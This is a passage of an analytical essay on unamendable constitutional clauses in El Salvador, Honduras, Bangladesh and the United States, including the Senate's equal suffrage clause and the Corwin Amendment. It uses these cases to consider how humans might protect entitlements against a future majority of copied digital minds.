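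The new version of Article 248 kept the ban on amending the rules about alternation. Six months later, on 31 July 2025, the Assembly amended them anyway, by 57 votes to 3. It deleted the ban on consecutive presidential terms and the penalty for promoting re-election, lengthened the term to six years, and abolished the second round of presidential elections. A transitional rule ended Bukele's current term in 2027 instead of 2029, so he could run under the new rules two years sooner.

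The Assembly approved and ratified the amendments in one sitting. It could ratify an amendment only after the official gazette had published it, so a deputy held up certificates of publication for texts approved a few hours earlier. El Salvador Now's *Nuevas Ideas relied on Diario Oficial certifications to ratify constitutional amendments* (2025) reports that the whole process ran from 4:34 to 9:57 p.m., while Olmedo gives a duration of three hours and forty-seven minutes.

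### The arguments and the lawsuits

The ruling party said the amendments would reduce the cost of elections and bring stability. Dinero's *Asamblea Legislativa aprueba reformas para reelección presidencial indefinida* also cites the aim of bringing the rules into line with the popular will. Holding all elections on one day saves money, but that doesn't justify removing a term limit.

La Opinión's *Pese a críticas, Nayib Bukele defiende reelección indefinida en El Salvador* (2026) reports a better defence that Bukele gave in July 2026. He told critics who thought indefinite re-election unconstitutional that a legislative supermajority had changed the constitution, and that the people had given his party this supermajority in free elections. He also listed countries without such limits, including Canada, Germany and Japan. Most of the countries he named have parliamentary governments, in which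 a majority of legislators can remove the head of government between elections. In appealing to the supermajority, he ignores that an unamendable clause is meant to bind supermajorities too. The 57 votes came to 95% of the Assembly, enough to meet almost any threshold a constitution might set. Digital minds that had copied themselves into a similar majority could use the same argument to defend repealing a human entitlement.

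Claudia Ortiz, one of three opposition legislators, filed the first suit against the amendments on 8 August 2025. She argued that even a constitutional amendment could not lawfully alter the system of government, according to El Salvador Now's *Constitutional Challenge Filed Against Reform Allowing Indefinite Presidential Reelection* (2025). En Segundos' *Diputada presenta recurso contra la reelección indefinida en El Salvador* (2025) reports that she also argued the change violates alternation in power, one of the constitution's most important principles. A left-wing movement filed a second suit that month and a workers' group announced a third, according to El Salvador Now's *Citizens Urge Supreme Court to Declare Indefinite Reelection Unconstitutional* (2025). All these suits went to the chamber whose judges the ruling party had installed in 2021.

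None of them had stopped Bukele's candidacy by late 2026. On 20 November the electoral tribunal registered him for the election of 28 February 2027. Infobae's *Tribunal Supremo Electoral de El Salvador admite la candidatura presidencial* (2026) reports that the tribunal found no constitutional or legal prohibition on his candidacy. That spring the legislature had also gained more influence over the tribunal by taking from the political parties the right to propose candidates for three of its five seats.

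### Three routes around an explicit clause

Getting around an unamendable clause takes the fewest people when a court reinterprets it. In each country, five judges reversed a clause's effect without changing its wording. Better drafting would not have prevented this, because someone always has to apply the words, and the Salvadoran articles were already about as plain as a legal text can be. The Honduran judges openly set the text aside, so they did not need an ambiguity.

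Both countries replaced judges on their high courts before those courts reinterpreted the term limits. In 2009 the Honduran Supreme Court had treated Zelaya's attempt to change the term limit as grounds for removing him. The Salvadoran judges of 2020 had called the waiting period unamendable. Neither court would probably have reversed itself so soon with the same members. Colombia's constitution has no eternity clause, but its Constitutional Court blocked a referendum on a third consecutive term for President Álvaro Uribe in 2010, and he left office. The independence of the judges seems to have mattered more than the constitution's wording. A legislative majority that wants to repeal an entitlement will often be large enough to choose the judges too, a problem that "Who decides what cannot be changed" discusses.

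Only El Salvador changed its amendment procedure. Unlike Portugal, it left its list of protected rules alone, so the change to Article 248 gave the Assembly no legal authority over alternation. The change only removed the requirement for an election between approval and ratification. Under the old procedure, an amendment approved in July 2025 would have needed ratification by the legislature to be elected in 2027. An entrenchment clause that protected the procedure as well as the entitlement would prevent such a change, but an intervening election would help humans little if digital minds could multiply before it took place.

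Term limits may be unusually hard to defend. They frustrate one powerful person, who often controls the party that appoints the judges, and they can also frustrate voters who like that person. Olmedo cites a finding that 67.3% of Salvadorans had some or a lot of confidence in Bukele, though 57.9% thought people might suffer for criticising him or the government. A digital majority would have less reason to remove a provision guaranteeing humans a cheap minimum income than one guaranteeing them a tenth of all resources.

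### What the explicit text still achieved

No Honduran president served a second term for more than thirty years after 1982, and no Salvadoran president served consecutive terms for four decades after 1983. The unamendable clauses were only part of the reason, since rival parties also had an interest in keeping each other's presidents to one term. But because of the clauses, a president who wanted to stay in office had to control a court first. In both countries that required an illegal mass dismissal of judges, and in 2023 the Inter-American Court ruled that Honduras had violated the rights of the judges it removed.

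Foreign governments imposed few lasting penalties for the removal of the term limits. The United States condemned El Salvador's 2021 ruling as unconstitutional. It published no official position on the 2025 amendments, and international media reported that unnamed American officials supported them.

The text has been more useful as a standard for identifying violations. Olmedo can point to a ban that the ruling party had kept in force six months before breaking it, whereas Indian lawyers must argue about whether a feature is basic before they can accuse Parliament of destroying it. The legislature still invokes Article 248. The Asamblea Legislativa de El Salvador's *Acuerdo de Reforma Constitucional N° 6* (2026), an amendment on another subject, describes the article as setting the limits and rules that the Assembly must follow.

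The drafters of Germany's Basic Law also wanted to force anyone who destroyed the constitution to do so openly. Landau and colleagues note that something similar happened in Niger in 2009, when the Constitutional Court relied on an unamendable term limit to reject President Mamadou Tandja's planned referendum on staying in power. Tandja dissolved the court, held the referendum anyway, and lost power in a military coup the following February. In Honduras and El Salvador, judges supplied the legal cover that the German drafters had wanted to deny. Salvadoran election officials never had to choose openly between the president and the law, because they could cite a judgment when they let him run in 2024 and an amendment when they registered him again in 2026.

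## Bangladesh: an unamendable clause written by one party's majority

Bangladesh's 1972 constitution had no unamendable clause. In 2011 the governing party, the Awami League, added one by the same procedure as any other amendment. Judges annulled it on 17 December 2024, four months after an uprising drove the party from power. The term limits in Honduras and El Salvador, by contrast, were part of the original constitutions. Humans who wanted protection from a digital majority would more likely be in the Awami League's position, adding a guarantee to an existing constitution while they still had the votes.

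### What the party made permanent

Under Article 142, Parliament can amend the constitution with the votes of two thirds of all its members. On 30 June 2011 it passed the Fifteenth Amendment, which changed the constitution in 54 places and inserted Article 7B. This article made the Preamble and the constitution's first three parts unamendable, along with every other article "relating to the basic structures of the Constitution", according to the text in *Writ Petition No.9935 of 2024*, the Supreme Court of Bangladesh judgment that later annulled it. The three parts describe the republic, set out principles of state policy and list the fundamental rights. They contain more than fifty articles, about a third of the constitution. Article 7B was in Part I, so it could not be amended either.

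Any minority would want some of these provisions protected, such as those on equality and free speech. But the party also protected its own symbols and compromises. One article in Part I required public offices to display the portrait of Sheikh Mujibur Rahman, the country's first leader and the father of the prime minister, Sheikh Hasina. Another made Islam the state religion, while Part II made secularism a principle of state policy. Because both were unamendable, no later Parliament could have chosen between them.

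Sarker's *From Fortress to Forums* reports a further criticism that the clause protected the articles in these parts but did not stop a majority from adding new ones, which would become permanent at once. If a guarantee for humans were drafted this way, digital minds with two thirds of the votes could use it to entrench their own privileges.

### The end of caretaker governments

The same amendment abolished the country's system of caretaker governments for elections. Since 1996, each government had handed over power at the end of its term to a caretaker government of people outside party politics, usually led by a retired chief justice. The caretaker government had about ninety days to help the Election Commission hold a fair vote.

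The parties had agreed to the caretaker system because none of them trusted another to run an election. The Supreme Court of Bangladesh's *Civil Appeal No.112 of 2025* recounts how the Awami League, then in opposition, led the campaign for the system against the governing Bangladesh Nationalist Party (BNP). In December 1994, 147 opposition members resigned from Parliament. The opposition boycotted the election of February 1996, and the resulting Parliament approved the system by 268 votes to none and dissolved itself four days later. That Parliament was far less representative than the one that abolished the system in 2011, but it adopted the change its opponents had demanded.

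Caretaker governments oversaw the elections of 1996, 2001 and 2008, and the party that had last governed lost each time. But the system had faults. For example, the caretaker government that took office in January 2007 stayed in power for almost two years with the army's backing.

On 10 May 2011 the Appellate Division, the higher of the Supreme Court's two divisions, held by four votes to three that the 1996 amendment violated the basic structure of the constitution. It made the ruling apply only to the future and allowed the next two elections to take place under caretaker governments. Parliament abolished the caretaker system seven weeks later anyway. The petitioners in the 2024 case said that on 29 May a parliamentary committee had unanimously recommended keeping the system, that it had met Hasina the next day, and that on 5 June it had recommended abolition. They also said that Parliament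 passed the whole amendment five days after receiving the bill, without debating any of its articles. The government of 2024 did not dispute this account, but it had no reason to defend its predecessor.

The Awami League won the elections of 2014, 2018 and 2024 while in office, and its opponents accepted none as fair. Security forces killed many hundreds of people during a student-led uprising in the summer of 2024, but the uprising forced Hasina out, and an interim government took over.

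### How a ban on amendment can be an unconstitutional amendment

Two judges of the High Court Division, Farah Mahbub and Debasish Roy Chowdhury, heard the challenge to the Fifteenth Amendment and annulled Article 7B, its ban on amendment, as an unconstitutional amendment. Parliament had used Article 142 to create Article 7B, so the ban was itself an amendment. In 1989 the Appellate Division had adopted the basic structure doctrine from India and held that amendments are a kind of law. Under Article 7, any law that conflicts with the constitution is void, and all power belongs to the people. The judges concluded that a Parliament amending the constitution on the people's behalf may not take that power away from later elected parliaments.

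Article 7B's protection of itself made no difference, because a court first asks whether Parliament had the power to adopt a clause. If Parliament lacked that power, the clause cannot protect anything, including itself. This reasoning fits Roznai's view that the people only delegate the amending power, and the usual German view that Parliament cannot add to the eternity clause.

Some of the supporting reasons in the Supreme Court of Bangladesh's 2024 judgment are weaker. The judges quoted a 1934 English decision that no Parliament can bind its successors. But the British Parliament has no written constitution above it, and in Bangladesh the basic structure doctrine already binds every future Parliament. The judges also held that Article 7B could not belong to the basic structure because it was not an original provision, yet they held that caretaker government, which Parliament had added in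 1996, did belong to it. They presumably thought the two differed because the main parties had agreed on caretaker government, while one party had imposed Article 7B. That distinction is reasonable, but it has nothing to do with whether a provision is original.

The judges had a stronger case on the referendum. Since 1991, Article 142 had required a popular vote on any change to the Preamble, to three other articles, or to the referendum requirement itself. The Fifteenth Amendment repealed the requirement without holding a vote. The judges could see that this broke the rules without relying on a theory of basic structure, and they restored the requirement. El Salvador's amendment procedure lacked this kind of protection. Although a military government first introduced Bangladesh's referendum rule by decree in 1978, an elected Parliament adopted it again in 1991.

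The judges also annulled Article 7A, which made it sedition to undermine citizens' confidence in the constitution by force or by "any other un-constitutional means". They thought the offence was too vague for people to know what they could lawfully say, and they understood the penalty to be death. But they refused to annul the whole Fifteenth Amendment, because it contained useful provisions, including ones on the environment and the position of women.

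The judges may well have been right, but they heard only one side of the argument because no large party defended Article 7B. The BNP and Jamaat-e-Islami, the main Islamist party, joined the case to oppose the amendment, and the attorney general, whose office would normally have defended it, supported the challenge.

### One doctrine, two opposite results

The 2011 majority and the 2024 judges both claimed to be protecting democracy. The 2011 majority thought that letting unelected people govern, even if only between elections, was contrary to the people's sovereignty and the republic's democratic character. It also worried about judicial independence, since a chief justice who expected to lead the next caretaker government might want to please politicians.

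The 2024 judges reasoned that democracy depends on free and fair elections, and that caretaker governments had become part of the basic structure because they made such elections possible. They relied heavily on events since 2011, including three disputed elections and an uprising, which the earlier majority could not have considered. These events show that abolishing the system helped one party stay in power, but they do not prove the judges' further claim that only a caretaker government can hold a fair election. India, for example, has held many credible elections with the government still in office.

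The 2011 ruling against the system still stood after the 2024 judgment. On 20 November 2025, seven judges of the Appellate Division unanimously set the 2011 ruling aside. BSS's *SC reinstates caretaker government system* quotes them as finding it "tainted by several cited errors". They published their reasons in March 2026. The restored system will apply only after the present Parliament's term, according to The Daily Star's *Caretaker govt system restored automatically*.

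Mahtab (2026), in *A Moderate Account of Constituent Power*, explains that in 1989 the Court treated constituent power as something the people use once, at the founding. The judges of 2025 held that the people had used it again in the mass movement of 1990, and once more through the Parliament of 1996. They therefore placed the caretaker amendment above other amendments and called the caretaker system a basic feature that Parliament cannot remove. They also wrote that parts of the basic structure wear out and need "periodic reinforcements and retrofitting".

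This theory is risky for humans. If a mass movement and a later vote in Parliament can add to the basic structure, then a movement of several billion digital minds would have a strong claim to do the same after a vote in a Parliament they controlled. Mahtab asks how anyone could tell which later amendments express constituent power, and whether judges should decide this only in hindsight.

### Flexible limits and changing judges

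Sarker welcomes the return to limits that judges define case by case. He argues that Article 7B cut the constitution off from the society it served, whereas judges can protect essential principles and still let Parliament revise the rest. The 2011 amendment gives this argument some support, because the text of Article 7B protected the display of a portrait in the same way as freedom of speech. A court applying the basic structure doctrine would hardly have treated the portrait as essential.

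One objection is that the doctrine's content depends on who sits on the bench. In August 2024 the chief justice and five other judges of the Appellate Division resigned after protesters demanded that they go. The interim government chose Syed Refaat Ahmed as the new chief justice, and he wrote the November 2025 judgment. In it he quotes his own prologue to the papers of his father, Syed Ishtiaq Ahmed, a lawyer who had proposed a plan for neutral governments in 1995. Farah Mahbub, who had written the High Court's judgment, also sat on the bench. These facts don't show that the judges decided dishonestly, and many Bangladeshis supported the result. But if the doctrine's meaning changed with each government, a minority could hardly rely on it for protection.

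Mostafa Asgar Sharifee, an advocate who joined the 2024 case on his own behalf, wanted the judges to abandon the doctrine. He blamed earlier rulings for helping to bring about authoritarian rule, and argued that Parliament and referendums should shape the constitution. His proposal would leave humans with no protection if digital minds controlled both. Fixed lists and court rulings can both be partisan. The Awami League's list reflected its majority in Parliament, and the later rulings may have reflected a change of judges. But people can at least object to a written list while it is still a proposal.

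### The ruling of July 2026 and the unfinished reforms

The Appellate Division upheld the High Court's judgment on 9 July 2026. Prothom Alo's *SC verdict upholds reinstatement of caretaker govt and referendum provisions* names three sets of appellants, all of whom had opposed the Fifteenth Amendment. One set, a group of four citizens, wanted the whole amendment annulled, according to the Dhaka newspaper Ajker Patrika. The Court dismissed the appeals and so refused to annul any more of the amendment. None of the appellants had asked it to bring back Article 7B.

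Lawyers quoted in Bangla Mirror's *Appellate Division upholds HC verdict restoring caretaker govt, referendum in constitution* (2026) said the Court had left everything else in the amendment to Parliament. This includes the principles of state policy, although changing the Preamble or the article that lists the main principles now requires a referendum again.

Parliament also has to deal with the July National Charter, a programme of constitutional reforms that came out of the uprising. *Judicial Authority and Democratic Legitimacy* notes that the charter called for the return of caretaker governments and for a referendum on constitutional changes. Voters approved its reforms in February 2026, on the same day that the BNP won a general election, but in July Parliament still had to decide how to carry them out. Bonik Barta's *SC upholds ruling restoring caretaker govt provisions, referendums*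 reports that the law minister promised a caretaker government would oversee the next election and said consultations would settle the system's final form. If the Court meant that the 1996 design is unamendable, Parliament may have less freedom to change it than the minister assumed.

### Guarantees adopted by a majority that expects to lose

The majority that the Awami League held in 2011 came from an election that a caretaker government had run and most observers had accepted. But the party used that majority to abolish the caretaker system, under which it was most likely to be voted out, and in the same act used Article 7B to make its other choices permanent. Its opponents could then describe the article as a tool of one-party rule, even though it also protected everyone's fundamental rights.

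A human majority that expected digital minds and rushed through an unamendable guarantee would invite the same accusation. Digital citizens could also quote a line the High Court relied on from *Kesavananda*, that no single generation can bind later ones.

Humans would do better to follow the example of 1996, when a Parliament with hardly any electoral legitimacy created a system that lasted fifteen years because its opponents wanted it too. That would mean seeking the agreement of the first digital citizens while there were still few of them. Copies of those citizens might remember having agreed, which would make it harder for them to say they were never consulted. Digital minds that other developers built later would have no such memory, and they could form the majority.

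## The United States Senate: a rule that only the protected party can waive

At the Philadelphia convention of 1787, delegates from the small American states feared that a legislature based on population would leave them permanently outvoted. The convention therefore gave every state two senators, regardless of population. Article V, which sets out how to amend the constitution, bars depriving any state of its "equal Suffrage in the Senate" without its consent. This equal suffrage clause is a consent rule, meaning that others may remove the entitlement only if the party it protects agrees.

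### A veto on one subject

Congress can propose an ordinary amendment by a two-thirds vote of each house, or a convention can propose one if two thirds of the state legislatures request it. The amendment takes effect once three quarters of the states, currently 38 of 50, ratify it, even if the rest object. Near the end of the Constitutional Convention of 1787, Roger Sherman of Connecticut warned that three quarters of the states might one day abolish a particular state or take away its equality in the Senate.

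*What in the Constitution Cannot Be Amended?* (Linder, 1981) describes Sherman's attempts to prevent this. Sherman moved to require every state's agreement for any amendment, and lost by seven votes to three. He then proposed giving each state a veto over changes to its internal affairs or its equal vote, and lost by eight to three. James Madison objected that every state would soon demand exceptions of its own. Gouverneur Morris of Pennsylvania then proposed protecting the equal vote alone, and the delegates agreed without debate because the small states were complaining and could still refuse to join the union. India's princes could also refuse to join when they bargained, but two thirds of Parliament could repeal the guarantee they obtained.

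Until 1808, Article V also barred any amendment to the clauses on importing slaves and on direct taxes, even if every state wanted one. The equal suffrage clause has no end date, but a state may give up its equal vote. It could trade that vote for something it valued more, without anyone having to break or replace the constitution. The clause is also narrower than a unanimity rule, which would let each state block every amendment. Americans have adopted 27 amendments without repealing the clause.

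Under a consent rule, someone has to consent on the protected party's behalf. The Heritage Foundation's *Prohibition on Amendment*, an essay by the law professor Robert Natelson, leaves open whether a state legislature could consent alone and whether the state could later withdraw its consent. Humans living among digital minds would have a harder problem, because they would have no legislature of their own. They would need an assembly or referendum that only humans controlled, and a rule on whether a majority of humans could give up an entitlement for the rest.

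### Why a state's protection does not shrink

Wyoming had 588,753 residents in July 2025, according to the Census Bureau figures in Rhode Island Department of Labor and Training's *State Population Estimates* (2026). California had about 39.4 million, or 67 times as many. Each elects two of the hundred senators, and each can refuse to give up its equal vote. At the first census, in 1790, Virginia had about thirteen times as many people as Delaware. The ratio between the largest and smallest states has since grown fivefold, but the smallest state's veto is no weaker, because the clause protects each state's equal vote regardless of population.

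If ten billion digital minds became residents of California and the census counted them, Wyoming's share of the national population would fall from 0.17% to less than 0.006%. Under the present formula for dividing seats in the House of Representatives, California would hold 386 of the 435 and every other state would hold one. But California would still have only two senators and one vote in fifty on ratifying an amendment, and Wyoming could still refuse to give up its equal vote in the Senate, however many copies anyone made in California.

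The veto belongs to the state, though, not to its current residents. Six hundred thousand digital minds registered in Wyoming would outnumber its human residents and, if they could vote, might consent on the state's behalf to the loss of its equal representation in the Senate.

American courts have not treated a change in a state's electorate as a violation of the state's rights. In *Leser v. Garnett* (1922), opponents of votes for women argued that adding so many voters without Maryland's consent destroyed the state's autonomy. The Supreme Court replied that the Fifteenth Amendment, which forbids denying the vote because of race, was similar in character and had been valid for half a century. Linder cites a 1910 article claiming that the Fifteenth Amendment was itself void, because a state with a different electorate was a different state. That argument would have let states keep excluding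 Black voters, and the Court was right not to accept anything like it. But a consent rule protects its original beneficiaries only if newcomers cannot take over the group that gives consent.

### Packing the union

A majority that cannot win over enough existing states to amend the Constitution might create new ones. *Pack the Union* (2020), an unsigned note in the Harvard Law Review, proposed this as a way to give every American citizen an equal vote. Congress would shrink Washington, D.C., to a few federal buildings and the National Mall, then admit the city's 127 neighbourhoods as states. The note chose Washington because Congress would not need any state's consent to divide it, and because its voters overwhelmingly support the Democratic Party.

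In *A serious proposal to exploit the loophole in the U.S. Constitution* (The Universe of Discourse, 2020), a blogger recalls having already described the same trick in 2007 as a way to turn the country into a dictatorship.

Let *k* be the number of the 50 existing states that support an amendment, and *n* the number of new states, all of them supporters. Ratification requires

*k* + *n* ≥ ¾(50 + *n*), which simplifies to *n* ≥ 150 − 4*k*.

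| Existing states in favour | New states needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 37 | 2 | 39 of 52 |
| 30 | 30 | 60 of 80 |
| 25 | 50 | 75 of 100 |
| 20 | 70 | 90 of 120 |
| 6 | 126 | 132 of 176 |
| 0 | 150 | 150 of 200 |

The plan needs four more new states for each existing state that withdraws its support. With all 127 neighbourhoods admitted, the support of six existing states would be enough to ratify an amendment. About 700,000 people live in Washington, so roughly 0.2% of Americans would control 72% of the states, without any copying of voters.

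Congress would still have to propose the amendments, and winning two thirds of the House would be harder for this plan than ratification. If each new state adds one representative to the present 435, and *h* existing members are in favour, the plan needs *n* ≥ 870 − 3*h* new states. The plan's minimum of 96 new states, based on the last time the Democrats controlled both Congress and the presidency, corresponds to 258 supporters in the House. With a bare majority of 218, it would need 216 new states. A convention would avoid the House vote, and 75 states out of 100 could demand one, but Americans have never used this route to propose an amendment.

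Most of the plan's legal steps are ordinary. Primus (2021), in *Written testimony of Professor Richard Primus*, told a Senate committee that Congress has always admitted states by ordinary law and that it can turn ten Washington neighbourhoods into ten states. The main restriction is that Congress needs the consent of their legislatures to divide or combine existing states. Pilon (2021) disagreed about Washington, arguing that it is not ordinary federal territory from which Congress can form states, and that courts might want to rule on the question.

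Congress has also admitted states for party advantage. In 1864 Republicans made Nevada a state days before the presidential election, although the 1860 census had found only 6,857 people there. Silver mining had since brought in more, but Nevada was still very small for a state. Admitting 127 states would be a much larger step, and voters and judges seem unlikely to accept it as normal, but the constitution's text sets no maximum.

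### A Senate without power

Admitting the new states would not remove the equal suffrage clause, so Wyoming could still refuse to have fewer senators than any other state. *Pack the Union* therefore proposes leaving every state with equal votes in the Senate but moving the Senate's powers to a body that represents citizens equally. That body would pass laws, confirm judges, ratify treaties and try impeachments. The Senate could review bills but not stop them, much like Britain's House of Lords. The paper itself calls this a "hyper-formalistic dodge".

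The clause's wording supports a narrow reading, since it protects equal voting power "in the Senate" and does not mention the Senate's powers. The convention also voted down Sherman's wider protection for the states' internal affairs, which suggests that the delegates meant the exception to be narrow. Natelson makes a related point about Article V as a whole, that when a text lists particular exceptions, readers normally assume there are no others. But he leaves open whether an amendment could transfer the Senate's powers or even abolish the Senate.

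One objection is that the small states asked in 1787 for an equal vote in a body that makes decisions. The note cites Linder's view that courts should uphold amendments reducing the Senate's powers unless their purpose is to reduce the influence of small states. His test would allow an amendment that moved the power over treaties to another body for efficiency. It would probably defeat this plan, whose author openly wants to end the small states' advantage. But courts often struggle to determine a legislature's purpose, and more careful sponsors would state a different one.

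It is also uncertain whether an American court would intervene. The Supreme Court has never struck down an amendment because of its content, and in 1939 it left Congress to decide whether states had ratified an amendment in time.

Britain's House of Lords lost its veto over most bills in 1911, though the chamber itself remained. The government threatened to have the king create hundreds of new lords who would outvote the existing ones, so the lords passed an act that left them only a power to delay those bills. They consented, in a sense, but only because they expected to lose more by refusing. A human assembly with a veto could face the same threat if a digital majority controlled its membership.

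### Repealing the clause first

The alternative to emptying the Senate would be the two-step repeal that Portugal used. Thirty-eight states would repeal the equal suffrage clause and then reduce the small states' representation. The constitutional scholar Akhil Amar has called this a "sly scheme", but Article V does not expressly forbid it. The law professor George Mader argues that the clause protects the equal vote but not itself. According to Legal History Blog's *Mader on Constitutional Unamendability* (2016), he finds two truly unamendable provisions in the original constitution: one that expired in 1808 and the ban on religious tests for office.

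Mader's reading follows the text closely, but under it the clause has hardly any function. Sherman feared what three quarters of the states might do, and on this reading the same three quarters would only have to vote once more to do it. In 1855 the Supreme Court called the exceptions in Article V permanent and unalterable, but only in passing, and no later case has tested the remark. Unlike the Honduran term limit, the clause does not expressly protect itself, so a court would have to read that protection into it, as most German lawyers do with Article 79(3).

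Linder recognizes that judges might still let such an amendment stand, because blocking it may drive a determined, overwhelming majority to write a whole new constitution, and other minorities could then lose their protections too. He thinks this risk is small for the Senate and weighs it against the value of judges following the text. The risk would be larger for humans, because a digital majority could grow until replacing the constitution looked easier than negotiating with the humans who held the veto.

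### Limiting the number of groups

Giving votes to groups instead of individuals prevents digital minds from gaining power by copying themselves only if nobody can freely create new groups or take away the power that each group holds. The American constitution protects only weakly against both. If humans had one vote and digital minds had another, a trillion copies would not change the balance. But if each family of digital minds, or each data centre, could become a separate group, copying could change the balance again.

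Fixing the list of groups, or requiring the existing groups to agree before anyone adds another, would work better than setting a minimum population for new groups. Congress once required territories seeking statehood to have 60,000 free inhabitants, but digital minds could meet any such minimum by copying themselves. Cyprus and Belgium have given separate votes to named communities instead of an open-ended number of states.

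A majority could make a chamber's veto worthless by moving legislative power to another body. Drafters could prevent this by attaching the veto to the entitlement instead, so that no law from any source may reduce, for example, a minimum income without the consent of human representatives. The constitution would also need to address consent obtained under pressure. *Pack the Union* recounts that after the Civil War, Congress made southern states ratify the Fourteenth Amendment before they could regain representation in Congress. The amendment served a just cause by extending citizenship to former slaves, but the same method would also work for an unjust amendment.

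### Unequal citizens

The standard objection to the Senate is that it gives some citizens far more political weight than others. A resident of Wyoming has 67 times as much representation there as a resident of California. In *Senate Democracy*, Orts cites a projection that thirty senators will represent two thirds of Americans by 2040. He thinks the imbalance is bad enough that Congress should correct it by ordinary statute rather than by amendment, though such a statute would conflict with the constitution's plain words. At the Constitutional Convention, James Wilson of Pennsylvania asked whether the government was "for men, or for the imaginary beings called states". In 1964 the Supreme Court required both chambers of every state legislature to represent people equally, and rejected the Senate as a precedent for doing otherwise.

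If a chamber gave the same number of seats to 8 billion humans as to 792 billion digital minds, each human would have 99 times the weight of a digital mind. This is less extreme than it sounds, given how much more weight the Senate gives a resident of Wyoming than a Californian. But a Californian who wants more weight can move to Wyoming, while a digital mind presumably cannot become a biological human, so unequal votes between kinds of mind would be harder to justify than unequal votes between places.

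*Pack the Union* distinguishes between letting a minority block certain decisions and letting it impose its own. The Senate allows both. In 2017, nearly half the bills and nominations that passed the Senate had the support of senators representing less than half the population. The distinction favours a narrower arrangement for humans, such as a veto confined to cuts in a minimum income. This would allow them to keep the income, but not to choose judges or pass laws for everyone else.

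## The Corwin Amendment of 1861: an attempt to protect slavery for ever

In March 1861 Congress proposed adding another permanent exception to Article V, this time for slavery. The Corwin Amendment, named after Representative Thomas Corwin of Ohio, would have prohibited any later amendment that gave Congress power over slavery in the states. Too few states ratified it, and in 1865 the Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery throughout the country. It is uncertain whether the Thirteenth Amendment would have been lawful if the Corwin Amendment had been ratified.

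### What Congress proposed

Abraham Lincoln won the election of 1860 as a Republican who wanted to keep slavery out of the western territories. By February 1861 seven slave states had left the Union, and eight more were deciding whether to follow. *Stopping Time* (Bryant 2003) recounts how Congress looked for a compromise that would keep those eight in the Union. Senator John Crittenden of Kentucky wanted to guarantee slavery in every territory south of a line running to the Pacific, in amendments that nobody could later repeal. Neither house gave his plan the necessary two-thirds vote.

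Corwin's text was narrower, ruling out any amendment that would "authorize or give to Congress the power to abolish or interfere" with a state's "domestic institutions", including that of "persons held to labor or service". Like the constitution of 1787, it avoided the word "slave", and David Kilgore of Indiana, a Republican who supported the amendment, praised it for this. But the phrase "domestic institutions" could cover much more than slavery, and Owen Lovejoy, an abolitionist from Illinois, asked whether it included polygamy.

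Leading politicians of both parties agreed that Congress already had no power to abolish slavery in a state, so the ban on future amendments was the only new protection. Benjamin Stanton, an Ohio Republican, said slaveholders might want it because the free states would soon make up three quarters of the Union, as slave states left and new free states joined, and could then amend the constitution on their own. He said the South therefore needed protection from "the progress of public opinion in the free States". Slaveholders feared being outvoted by new states, much as humans might fear being outvoted by copied digital minds.

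The House of Representatives first voted 123 to 71 in favour, short of the two thirds required. Kilgore got the vote reopened, and on 28 February the House approved the amendment by 133 to 65, one vote more than it needed. The Senate debated through the night before Lincoln's inauguration on 4 March and passed it by 24 to 12, exactly two thirds. All the senators who opposed it were Republicans. One of them, Lyman Trumbull of Illinois, accepted that Congress could not interfere with slavery in the states but said that "no human being shall ever be made a slave by my vote".

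In his inaugural address, Lincoln said that he considered such a rule already implied in the Constitution and had "no objection to its being made express, and irrevocable". In *The Constitution America Could Have Had*, Albert (2023) writes that Lincoln "wanted to entrench evil into the Constitution". The address alone hardly supports the word "wanted", but Bryant notes that Lincoln had also let Republican leaders in Congress know he was willing to support the amendment.

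### Why it did not stop secession

Supporters hoped to reassure the slave states that had not yet seceded, and perhaps to separate them from those that had. Some Southern politicians resented the second aim. Southern politicians also objected that the amendment merely repeated a promise in the Republican platform not to interfere with slavery in the states. The argument of the 1850s had been about slavery in the territories, on which Lincoln refused to give way. Senator James Mason of Virginia compared the amendment to a bread pill, a placebo meant to calm the patient, and said that it would not influence his state by "one hair's breadth". He voted for it anyway, as did every other Democrat who voted, probably because none of them could have explained to voters at home a vote against a guarantee for slavery.

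War began in April, and four of the eight undecided states joined the Confederacy. A few states still ratified the amendment.

| State | Ratified | Withdrew ratification |
|---|---|---|
| Kentucky | 4 April 1861 | No |
| Ohio | 13 May 1861 | 31 March 1864 |
| Rhode Island | 31 May 1861 | 30 June 2026 |
| Maryland | 10 January 1862 | 7 April 2014 |
| Illinois | 2 June 1863 | 4 April 2022 |

An Illinois convention also voted for the amendment in February 1862, although Congress had asked state legislatures to approve it. The Unionist government of Virginia, which controlled only part of the state, approved it the same month.

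Congress set no deadline, so the amendment is still formally open for ratification. The Rhode Island General Assembly gave this as a reason for withdrawing its approval in 2026, pointing out that the Twenty-seventh Amendment, proposed in 1789, became law in 1992. It is unsettled whether a state can withdraw its approval. Even if 38 states ratified the Corwin Amendment today, slavery would not return, because the text restricts only future amendments and the Thirteenth is already in force. But it might obstruct a new amendment on another "domestic institution". In 1963 a Texas legislator proposed ratifying it, probably because of federal pressure to end racial segregation, but the proposal died in committee.

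### Could the Thirteenth Amendment have followed it?

The first section of the Thirteenth Amendment abolishes slavery directly, and the second gives Congress power to enforce abolition. The philosopher Peter Suber points out in *Attempts to Amend the Federal Amendment Clause*, an appendix to his book on self-amendment, that the Corwin Amendment's wording may forbid only amendments that give power to Congress. On that reading, if three quarters of the states had ratified the Corwin Amendment in 1861 and the war had still ended as it did, the states could have abolished slavery by amendment, but could not have authorised Congress to enforce the ban against a state that ignored it.

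Senator Stephen Douglas of Illinois, who led the debate for the amendment, read it as a complete ban. Once ratified, he argued, it would control the meaning of Article V and be as sacred as the clause protecting the states' equal votes in the Senate. Article V gives him some support, since it makes every ratified amendment valid "to all Intents and Purposes" as part of the constitution. If the original text can limit the amending power, and an amendment has the same standing as the original text, then an amendment can limit that power too.

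Douglas added that only a unanimous vote of the states could undo the guarantee. The amendment's text did not require unanimity, although an earlier draft from Corwin's committee had. Under a unanimity rule, the Thirteenth Amendment could not have abolished slavery before 1995, when Mississippi ratified it.

One reply to Douglas is that the states could have repealed the Corwin Amendment first. Suber observes that, unlike Crittenden's plan, it did not expressly forbid its own repeal. Senator George Pugh of Ohio noticed this during the debate and said the text should exempt itself from amendment, but the House had already adjourned, so any change would have killed the proposal. Three quarters of the states could therefore have repealed the Corwin Amendment and then abolished slavery, or done both in a single amendment. They might not even have needed to mention the Corwin Amendment. Suber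 explains in *Amendment by Implication* that a later rule normally prevails over an earlier one of equal rank, although courts first try to reconcile the two.

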